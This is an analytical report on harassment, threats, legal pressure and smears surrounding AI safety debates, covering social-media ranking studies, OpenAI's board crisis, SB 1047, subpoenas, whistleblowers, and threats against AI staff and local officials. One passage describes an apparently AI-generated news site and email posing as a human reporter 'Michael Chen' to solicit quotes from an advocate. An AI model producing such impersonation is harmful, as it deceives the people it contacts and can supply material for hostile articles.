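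People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Seeing fewer of the posts lowered anger by about five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, and seeing more raised it by about as much, but emotions did not differ significantly afterwards.

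They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking posts by engagement may therefore spread hostility partly because it spreads political posts. Other evidence suggests that conflict plays a larger role. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents were especially likely to draw comments and "angry" reactions. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. If this also holds for arguments about AI, X may show Holt's essay to accelerationists who find it infuriating, even before anyone quotes it.

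The newest experiments give conflicting results on how much the feed changes people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents posing as invented Americans to run 1,120 X accounts for 24 days in November 2024. Across more than 200,000 post views, the For You feed showed the agents more toxic and polarising material than the chronological feed did. The agents could like posts, follow authors and read replies, but they wrote nothing, so the study covers only what X showed them.

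Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned real users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 finished. Neither feed changed how much people disliked the other party, but switching to the ranked feed made some political opinions more conservative. Posts in the ranked feed also had far more comments, with an average of 722 against 145 in the chronological feed. A few enormous threads inflate both averages, but the medians, 56 and 3, differ by an even larger ratio.

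For six months around the 2024 election, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternative rankings, most of which promoted posts meant to bridge political divides. The alternative rankings reduced dislike of the other party by only 0.03 standard deviations. They increased time on X by about 19 seconds a day, so a less divisive feed need not reduce the time people spend there. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their support for partisan violence did not detectably change.

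All these experiments concern hostile or divisive content and its effect on readers, and none reports how many abusive messages a targeted person received. That matters because harassment comes from a very small minority of viewers. If a change to the ranking raised the share of viewers who write to Holt from 0.10% to 0.15%, she would get 600 messages instead of 400. A survey of 5,000 viewers would then include about seven or eight senders instead of five, and the average viewer's feelings would barely change. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence that ranking does little to increase harassment. X's ranking plausibly makes pile-ons larger, mainly by showing them to more people, but the experiments don't show by how much.

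### How other networks differ

Reddit, Bluesky and Discord differ in who can speak to whom. So do LessWrong, the forum where much of the early argument about AI safety took place, and the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism.

| Network | Who can reply | Who removes posts | What downvotes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | In public communities, any user whom the moderators have not banned | Volunteer moderators in each community, and company staff | Push comments down and collapse those with low scores |
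| Bluesky | Anyone, unless the author restricts replies | Company moderators | There is no public downvote |
| Discord | Members of a server, in channels open to them | The server's owner and moderators, and company staff | There are none, and messages appear in order of time |
| LessWrong | Registered users, after moderators review a newcomer's first contribution | Site moderators, and some established authors on their own posts | Collapse comments with low scores |
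| EA Forum | Registered users, with similar checks on newcomers | Site moderators | Collapse comments with low scores |

Bluesky deals most directly with hostile quoting. Since 2024, its users have been able to prevent others from quoting a post or detach their post from an existing quote, so Holt could remove the link from the mocking post to her account. The attacker could still post a screenshot, but readers would have to search for her. By contrast, when Twitter first let authors limit replies in 2020, people who couldn't reply could still quote the post.

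Downvotes work well against abuse only if the voters disapprove of it. The Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues found so toxic have both downvotes and moderators. Members of an anti-AI community may well upvote an insult to people who make AI pictures, and their opponents may do the same in return. Downvotes can also bury polite but unpopular criticism, especially on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where established users' votes can count for more than a newcomer's.

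A closed Discord server can give a target somewhere to talk to friends without strangers interrupting. The same privacy would also help people planning a pile-on, since outsiders can't see the conversation and moderators may be taking part.

Moderators on LessWrong and the EA Forum have to approve new accounts, which makes it harder to attack someone with a dozen of them. Approval does less to stop a hostile regular who writes well and stays within the rules. Moderators also can't protect an author on other sites. Anyone can copy a sentence from a LessWrong essay to X and mock it in front of 400,000 people.

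## Attacks on people who want AI slowed or regulated

Safety advocates and their friends tend to use the word "attack" for several things. Suppose Holt's essay on licences annoys a large AI company. A columnist writes that her plan would hand the market to three firms, which is harsh criticism that Holt can answer. A blogger writes that a rival company pays her. If it doesn't, the claim is a false accusation, and her accounts can disprove it. The company's lawyers demand her emails for a court case, which is legal pressure, and a judge can narrow the demand. A stranger sends her a picture of a noose, which is abuse. Counting all of this as harassment would exaggerate how common harassment is, because honest people sometimes criticise harshly, go to court or get their facts wrong.

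### The directors who dismissed Altman

On November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. They were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on it.

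The directors had explained so little that other people guessed at their reasons. Some thought that a new research result had frightened the board. Others thought that effective altruists on the board had fired Altman to slow AI down, a theory that fit Toner and McCauley, who both had ties to the movement. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for putting the benefits of AI at risk.

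Toner denied this on X after she stepped down, writing that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that in December she told the Wall Street Journal the problem had been a lack of trust. She still declined to describe the events behind it. She may have had good legal reasons for her silence, but it left the public to choose between a vague official explanation and a much more interesting unofficial one.

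Very little of the online abuse is documented. Robison reports that Toner quickly acquired a "less-than-flattering rap online", which describes a bad reputation, but quotes no threat, slur or private message to either woman. Toner and McCauley very probably received some vile messages, given how many people were angry that week. Khosla's remark was harsh criticism. "Religion" is a jibe, and if Toner's account is true, he was wrong about the directors' motives, but he was an investor publicly objecting to a decision that affected his investment.

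The pressure that Toner herself described came from an unnamed lawyer for OpenAI. She told the Journal that the lawyer had warned her that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of a director, if she didn't resign at once. She called this an "intimidation tactic". Hers is the only published account of the conversation, and the lawyer may have sincerely believed the advice. But the advice was open to dispute, because the directors answered to a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and Toner argued that even the company's destruction could be consistent with that mission. Such a warning can be frightening, because a director who gets it wrong might face a lawsuit. But it concerned her conduct in office, and she could get a second opinion from another lawyer, which wouldn't help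 against harassment by large numbers of strangers.

### After Toner spoke

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it. She said the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, Altman lied to other directors to push her out. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. In March 2024, Altman had said he should have handled a dispute with a former director with more grace and care.

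Two replies followed within days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, describes them in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. One was an anonymous thread on X that got around 200,000 views and accused Toner of "outright lying". It correctly pointed out that a version of the model behind ChatGPT had been available to programmers before the chatbot came out, but a board could have known that and still been surprised by a product for the general public. The thread also contrasted Toner's statement that the directors hadn't wanted OpenAI to fall apart with her earlier remark that its destruction could fit the mission. Marcus answers that someone can prefer to avoid an outcome and still be prepared to accept it. His reading is fair but not the only one, and a critic could reasonably have asked Toner to explain. The thread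 instead called her a liar on evidence that doesn't show it, though readers could check its argument.

The other reply came from Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis. They wrote in The Economist, which had just published an essay by Toner and McCauley arguing that AI companies can't govern themselves. Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims, said they had found Altman forthcoming, and cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Marcus objects that they spent the essay refuting a claim the old board had never made, that an urgent safety problem had led to the dismissal. He also objects that they left out the review's finding of a "breakdown in trust".

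Marcus is right that trust was the real question. But he leaves out the new board's strongest point, the review's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. He also offers no evidence for calling Taylor and Summers Altman's "proxies". Their essay was hard criticism, published under their own names in the magazine that had printed Toner's argument. The review they relied on also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development, which undermines the story from November 2023.

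Sworn testimony has since made that story even harder to believe. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that before the dismissal he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the case against Altman therefore came from a senior scientist inside the company, and Toner and McCauley did not invent it. The testimony does not establish that the memo was accurate. Sutskever said that much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he had joined the call for Altman's return within days of voting to remove him.

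### Scott Wiener and the bill that would "jail founders"

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill would have made developers test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and report safety incidents. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and opposition from investors and technology companies then grew quickly.

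Much of the opposition was ordinary argument, consisting of predictions and judgements on which Wiener and his critics could honestly disagree. Andrew Ng, who once led Google's AI laboratory, thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Others feared that developers would be held responsible for whatever customers did with their models, or that only the largest companies could afford to comply. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) predicted a "chilling effect" on investment.

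TechCrunch later reported that some venture capital firms had spread the claim that the bill would send founders to jail, and that the Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted it among the misrepresentations of the bill. The claim had a basis in the text, which required developers to certify each year, "under penalty of perjury", that they were complying. But perjury means knowingly stating something false under oath. A founder who certified that her company had tested a model for help with bioweapons could go to prison if she knew that nobody had run any tests, but not simply because the tests had missed something.

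Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, raised a stronger version of this worry. He told Goldman that the standards were "frustratingly vague" and that the state could change the cost threshold. A founder might then have to swear to something without being sure what it meant. This is a good reason to rewrite the clause, but an honest misreading of a vague rule isn't perjury. Wiener also said that the attorney general could sue only if a company had failed to test or take precautions and a catastrophe then occurred.

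In August 2024 Wiener amended the bill to replace the criminal penalty with civil ones, and after that the claim about jail had no basis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, saying that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. There is therefore little reason to think that the claim about jail decided the veto.

A false claim about a bill can make harassment of its sponsor more likely, though the claim is not itself harassment and politicians have to tolerate many like it. The attacks on Timnit Gebru began with a story that made her look contemptible, and a founder who believes that a senator wants to imprison him similarly has a reason to hate that senator. Wiener told Goldman, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is", and accused a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Goldman also found much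 quarrelling and "snarky memes" on social media.

### Threats against legislators

The well-documented death threats against Wiener date from 2020 and have nothing to do with AI. They followed SB 145, a bill to give judges the same discretion over gay teenagers as over straight ones when deciding who goes on the sex offenders' register. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory called him a paedophile. PinkNews' *Trailblazing gay Democrat threatened with 'public execution' by 'homophobic, antisemitic' trolls* quotes one message that promised to kill him publicly and another that threatened to behead him. Wiener also said that a prominent QAnon follower had posted his personal information. Listing these threats beside the fight over SB 1047 makes that fight look more dangerous than the evidence supports.

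Wiener's public statements are modest evidence that he received no serious threats over SB 1047. He publicised the 2020 threats within days, on Facebook and Twitter. In the summer of 2024 he again complained in public about how opponents were treating him, but Goldman's account of those complaints includes no threats. If he had received serious ones over the bill, he would have had good reason to mention them. However, the police sometimes ask targets to keep quiet, and a politician who has been through one such campaign may no longer think a nasty email worth reporting.

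The other well-known case is Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who sponsored an AI safety bill there and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by AI investors and executives, targeted him. Obsolete, a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, describes the fund as spending millions against candidates who try to regulate AI. Such spending is lawful opposition, and the newsletter reports no threats of violence against Bores.

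Obsolete repeats a remark made to the New Yorker by someone familiar with an earlier fund, which the cryptocurrency industry had set up. This person summarised the fund's message to politicians as a promise to kill them, kill their families and "end your career". In context this is a boast about winning elections, though it sounds like a death threat when read alone. A court would be very unlikely to treat it as a true threat.

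Neither Wiener's case nor Bores's involves a documented threat of violence over an AI safety bill. The nearest case is the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis, which followed a vote in favour of a data centre. The attacker was apparently angry that Gibson had helped the industry, whereas Wiener and Bores had angered people by trying to restrain it.

### Subpoenas to advocacy groups

In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans. Encode, a small nonprofit that had co-sponsored SB 1047, supported it. On October 10, soon after Newsom signed the law, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said OpenAI was demanding his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of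 using its legal fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued. OpenAI therefore wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. Kwon added that deputies often serve legal papers and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

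Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, also received a subpoena. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk. He said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received such demands.

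OpenAI's question about money was reasonable. A rich opponent in a lawsuit might well pay sympathetic groups to make trouble, and the groups could hardly expect OpenAI to take their word that this hadn't happened. But *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a copy of TechCrunch's report on the dispute, says that OpenAI also sought Encode's communications about SB 53. It is hard to see what a state law on safety plans had to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Perhaps OpenAI suspected that Musk was also behind the campaign for the law, but a narrower request could have tested that.

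Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected in public, and said that doing so might put his career at risk. His objection matters because he had no obvious reason to side with Encode, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI set out to frighten anyone. A subpoena can have a proper purpose and still be a heavy burden for a group with a handful of staff, even if a company with a large legal department would barely notice it. Being able to ask a judge to narrow the demand gives the recipient real protection, but somebody has to pay for the legal work.

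Kwon's remarks about funding were also a kind of accusation, because his question encouraged readers to suspect that Musk controlled the groups, though he didn't say so. The groups could respond by publishing their accounts, but donors who wanted privacy would lose some of it.

In the same week, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called such claims inaccurate and pointed out that SB 53, which the company supported, exempts smaller developers. The exemption weakens the charge about start-ups but doesn't settle Anthropic's motives, because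 a company may sincerely fear a technology and also benefit from rules about it.

Sacks's post was harsh criticism, since it targeted a large company and did not abuse any individual. But his position gave it extra weight. A government official who calls safety concerns a business strategy can affect contracts and legislation, and he lowers his followers' opinion of people who share those concerns but have no business to promote.

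### A reporter who didn't exist

In April 2026, Calvin received an email from a "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), the email came from a generic address, offered only a written interview with loaded questions, and gave the title of an article that Chen supposedly hadn't written yet. Calvin could find no trace of Chen and forwarded the email to Johnston.

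Johnston concluded that AI had probably written the email and most of the site. Tom's Hardware reports that a detection tool flagged the email as AI-generated and the site's code contained a system for sending inquiries and collecting written answers. The code is stronger evidence, because detection tools make mistakes.

His evidence about who was behind the site was weaker at first. People had shared its articles on X only four times, and about half of that activity came from the president of a public relations firm. One of the firm's clients was a consultancy whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. Leading the Future then confirmed a link in a statement quoted by Obsolete, saying that an outside vendor had apparently used the platform "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. Nobody has shown that the fund's leaders knew about the vendor's use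 of the platform.

The email was deceptive but not abusive, and a single message is not harassment. The deception was still dangerous because an advocate who answered a fake reporter might supply quotes for a hostile article. Advocates who have learned to suspect fake reporters may also stop answering real ones.

Johnston and the reporter Taylor Lorenz later linked two X accounts to Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI, and the other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them. Obsolete reported that two weeks before the firebomb attack on Altman's home, "John Doomer" replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Some people associated with Leading the Future had blamed similar language from safety advocates for the attacks on Altman's property.

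If Lorenz and Johnston are right, people paid to discredit safety advocates were publishing violent posts in the advocates' name. This would be worse than an insult, because readers who saw the rifle could not have known that an opponent had posted it. Researchers who collect violent "anti-AI" posts could also be fooled. However, Obsolete summarises the link without giving the evidence for it, so it remains an allegation by two reporters, one of whom leads a group that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

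OpenAI has repeatedly denied any part in this. A spokesperson told Lorenz that the company had no corporate affiliation with either organisation and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, which the company describes as a personal donation. Obsolete argues that this distinction is convenient, since Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped set up the fund. Lehane says he has no role in its daily work or decisions. The donation shows that one of OpenAI's leaders supported the fund's political aims, but not that he knew about the fake reporter or the picture of a rifle.

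### People who resign in protest

Employees who leave an AI company to criticise it have also faced financial pressure. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Jacob Hilton, another researcher, signed and later said he had done so only to keep his equity.

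Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have existed. He said he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. Hetzner names the clause as a key reason so few former employees spoke up. It discouraged them without any hostile messages, so an outsider looking only for abuse would have missed it.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. His first post about it had more than 115 million views a day later, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), and 169 million by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was 28 times the audience for the post in which Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, explained his resignation in 2024. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his equity would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from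 a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

Some of the most important replies were friendly, though the critics outside Anthropic were harsher. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science who backed Coxon's warning, also conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but also set out how the company would go on developing AI.

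The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), that Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and that he chose his timing with the network's help. Goertzel says the press wrongly described a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. He grants that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt". A long-standing belief is no less sincere than a sudden one, but the criticism is still relevant because a warning sounds more like news when it comes from someone the evidence has just persuaded. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do. That is a more cautious claim than many readers probably took from the post.

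Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* mocked Coxon over a public campaign that he had started himself.

The most specific accusation came from Pirate Wires, a technology publication that is often hostile to the AI safety movement. Its September 24 post says that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organisation. One unnamed source also claimed that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

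Pirate Wires relied on sources whom readers can't assess. If the sources are right, Coxon may have misled people, which would be fair to report about someone asking for the public's trust. But he could have truthfully said he was working alone just after his post reached 100 million people, then hired help the following week. The claim about Soares would be more damaging because it implies planning before the resignation, but it rests on a single source. Neither claim bears on whether AI is dangerous, and companies and their critics both use publicists.

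Obsolete had already dismissed the broader theory that the whole thing was a fake grassroots campaign, arguing that no such campaign could get 100 million views in a day. That is a good argument against the idea that somebody manufactured the audience, but not against the later, narrower claim that a firm arranged the interviews.

There is less evidence of actual abuse. The closest thing to a report of it is Nathan Lambert's remark that "many factions" used personal details to make a scapegoat of Coxon. Whether those factions doxxed him depends on what the details were. Coxon mentioned no threats when he spoke to Mills the day after he resigned, though with an audience that size, it would be surprising if nobody had threatened him.

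## Threats against AI company staff, accelerationists and officials who back AI

Threats against people who build AI are better documented than threats against people who want to slow it down, mainly because large companies have security staff who keep records and call the police. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing records it had viewed, reported that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against Anthropic and OpenAI employees.

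Five days after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. The guard had good reason to be nervous, given the recent attack, but the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. It is still unclear whether the man was delivering a warning or a threat.

In the same month, according to the Journal, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin its employees' children as "punishment" for an alleged theft. This is much easier to classify than the lobby incident because it threatens violence against identifiable people. Il Post's summary of the Journal's findings describes several people who applied to AI companies, some perhaps under false names, and then posted hateful messages and threatened staff. Some may have reacted badly to being rejected, and others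 may never have wanted the job.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff at its offices. OpenAI's message to staff linked him to Stop AI, a protest group he had previously been associated with. The message summarized what the company had heard and did not give the man's own words, so it is weak evidence of what he said or why.

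Employees also see strangers applauding violence. After the firebombing, Angelo found Instagram and TikTok comments such as "He's not scared enough" (*OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, 2026). The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes a "limited but notable" number of supportive messages, far fewer than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. These comments are not threats, but an OpenAI engineer who reads them learns that some people would be pleased to see a colleague hurt.

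Il Post reports that almost 40% of leading technology companies disclosed spending on executive security in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier. That rise came before the attacks of April 2026 and covers the whole technology industry, so it is a poor measure of threats over AI.

### Threats typed to a chatbot

Anthropic reported threats against its executives and employees to the police at least nine times in 2026, according to police records that the San Francisco Standard reviewed and the San Francisco Focal summarised in *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In five of those cases, a user had made the threat to Claude or in a customer support chat. Each time, the company gave the police identifying details, such as a name, phone number or billing address, even when its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

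In June a user in Oklahoma, angry about a refund and unable to reach a human agent, wrote in an Anthropic support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. He confirmed to the Standard that he wrote the message, and said he was upset about glitches after spending more than $1,000 on credits to build an app. An Anthropic security employee found that he had a criminal history involving violence and thought the threat was credible, though the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man said that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" in reporting him and that he still uses Claude.

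On July 29 a user told Claude that he was taking 20 pounds of plastic explosive to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude responded with a suicide helpline and the emergency number, and Anthropic went to the police the next day. Its analyst told them that the offices were closed that week and that he did not find the threat credible, since the deadline had passed without an attack. It is unclear whether the police arrested anyone. When the Standard emailed the user in November, he declined to answer questions but complained about the damage AI does to "people with neurodivergent profiles".

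In August another user wrote that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". The user told the Standard that he had been "just fucking around" and was embarrassed. The employee who spoke to the police said he wasn't worried for his own safety but wanted a record of the incident.

김 (2026) reports a later case in the Korean news article *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* On November 24, a man in his forties near Seoul disliked one of Claude's answers and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic passed the message and his details to the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. On December 2, officers went to his home while a special unit stood by. They found no explosives, judged that he posed no danger and closed the case on the spot. He told them he had been angry and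 had sworn at the chatbot as a joke. Headlines elsewhere, including New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), called the visit a raid, which makes the man sound more dangerous than the police thought he was.

These messages are unusual because their senders may not have expected a person to read them. The July user clearly wanted someone to know, since he demanded that Claude call 911. The Korean man seems to have been swearing at a machine, and no employee would have felt threatened if the company had not been checking. Anthropic's nine reports therefore partly reflect how closely it monitors its service, and a company that read fewer chats would report fewer threats even if its users were just as angry.

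Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing for the American Prospect, calls this "pre-crime" policing. He notes that Anthropic reported the man with the rifle but refused to show the police his messages, citing company policy. Officers therefore could not easily check the accusation. He also found an Anthropic job advertisement that listed "activism" among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment, but it had told the Journal that tracking "persons of interest" helps it notice escalation early.

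Some of Boguslaw's evidence is less troubling than he suggests. In one example, security staff learned that a protest was starting early and planned a different route for an executive, to a hotel's service entrance, which did the protesters no harm. His complaint about the advertisement is stronger, because a security team that groups protests with bomb threats may start to treat protesters as suspects. Reporting doubtful threats is easier to defend, because an analyst can't reliably tell a joke about a rifle from a plan, although a mistaken report may send armed officers to the home of someone who only lost his temper.

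### Local officials

Local officials have no such security teams, and they have faced some of the most frightening hostility. On April 6, 2026, shots fired through the front door of Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis woke him, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026). A note about data centres made the attack a warning to Gibson and to any colleague thinking of voting the same way.

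Jennifer Zink, a Michigan township treasurer, resigned over what she called death threats. The Soufan Center, which monitored social media, found that local decisions about data centres produced some of the most threatening language, and that activists often subjected community officials to "vitriolic campaigns". Most of the violent language, however, was about sabotaging the buildings. The Center also reports that in Spain's Aragon region, where Amazon and Microsoft have built data centres, people seem angrier with elected officials than with the companies.

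The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage predicted that as executives improve their security, attackers will turn to local officials, who are easy to identify and have no guards. The Soufan Center says its own findings already support this. The dates fit the prediction less well, because the shots at Gibson's home came four days before the firebomb at Altman's. The prediction could still be right, since executives had been adding guards for years before that, but a simpler explanation for attacks on local officials is that councillors vote on buildings that will stand near people's homes and live among those people.

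Most opposition to data centres is lawful, and it often works. Nolan reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth a combined $98 billion between April and June 2025. Residents who want to stop a data centre therefore have much better methods than threatening a treasurer, which may lose them the sympathy of undecided officials.

### Accelerationists

No target in these incidents is identified as an accelerationist, although some employees of AI companies surely hold that view. Most accelerationists would not appear in company records. If a stranger threatened Tern, the imaginary blogger who wants companies to publish their models, no security department would file a report. Tern could go to the police, but would have to give them the legal name that the pseudonym hides. People who finance AI also have some reason to worry, since the manifesto that police found after the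 firebombing called for killing investors as well as chief executives.

People who favour AI also abuse its opponents. In the pro-AI Reddit communities described earlier, about two thirds of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. But it would be unfair to judge ordinary followers of e/acc by these posts or by the accounts "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Many of those communities argue about AI-generated pictures, which people can enjoy without being accelerationists, and a political organisation was allegedly behind the two accounts.

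### Sorting the senders by motive

The table sorts nine of these incidents by apparent motive. It leaves out the firebombing, which was an attack and not a message.

| Incident | Evidence of motive | Likely motive | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol message from Oklahoma | Sender's account to a reporter | Personal grievance over a refund | High |
| Bomb message from South Korea | Sender's statement to police | Personal grievance over Claude's answers | High |
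| Shooting at Gibson's home | The note | Opposition to local construction | Fairly high |
| Messages to Zink | Her account, and the dispute under way | Opposition to local construction | Fairly high |
| Plastic explosive message | A remark made months later | Anger at harm to neurodivergent people | Low |
| Threat to employees' children | The word "punishment" | Personal grievance over an alleged theft | Low |
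| Threat to OpenAI staff | The company's mention of Stop AI | Fear of extinction | Low |
| Rifle message about Amodei | Sender says he was joking | Unknown | None |
| Man in Anthropic's lobby | He said he came to warn someone | Unknown | None |

Only four of the nine have a motive that can be stated with much confidence, and none of those four involves fear of extinction. Lost work does not appear in the table, which is surprising because Il Post and the Soufan Center both found that economic fears account for much of the public's anger. People who fear for their jobs may mostly complain about companies in general, or they may be among the senders whose motives are unknown. Delusion is also missing, because a few lines in a newspaper are not enough to diagnose the man in the lobby, who may have imagined the danger to the executive or read a real threat online.

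Nine incidents that reached reporters can't establish how common each motive is. A man who lost his temper over a refund may also be more willing to explain himself to a journalist than someone who still means what he wrote. Almost anyone would tell the police they were joking, whether or not it was true.

### Whether warnings about AI cause the threats

In April 2026, after the firebombing, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Angelo reports that Lehane criticised both people who promise a life of leisure and "doomers", who in his view have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, wrote that the rhetoric of people who want to pause or stop AI "always had the potential to cause violence". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who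 writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Dawn that talk of extinction, rather than concern about jobs or the environment, had radicalised the firebombing suspect. Nolan replies that anger at AI is much broader than fear of extinction, and extends to jobs, energy, war and psychological harm. Amodei, quoted by Boguslaw, denies that leaders' warnings are the main cause of the public's dislike of AI and blames "a crisis of trust" in companies and governments. The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) likewise argues that the industry misunderstands the problem if it thinks new messaging will end the backlash. Valerie Sizemore, a co-founder of Stop AI, said its moderators had told the suspect that discussing violence on their server would get him banned.

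The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nolan and Amodei explain why millions of people dislike AI, whereas Weiss-Blatt explains why one man allegedly attacked a house, and they could all be right. A warning that reaches 100 million people could push one of them towards violence without shifting opinion polls. The suspect's reported writings make this plausible in his case, the most serious so far. But warnings about extinction are a weak explanation for the threats in general, because people can be angry about a refund or a nearby data centre without believing that AI will wipe out humanity.

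In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation put a warning of catastrophe in front of an enormous audience within a few days. This allows a test of the weaker claim that warnings cause some threats. If the claim is right, police records should show more threats after that week from people who mention extinction, and no similar rise in threats over refunds or construction. The test would be rough, because companies were probably watching more closely for threats that month.

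A clear rise would be a reason to choose words carefully and condemn violence plainly, but it would not show that the warnings were wrong or that people should have kept quiet. That advice would also apply to the companies because, as Nolan points out, their executives have spent years telling the public that AI might cause mass unemployment or human extinction.

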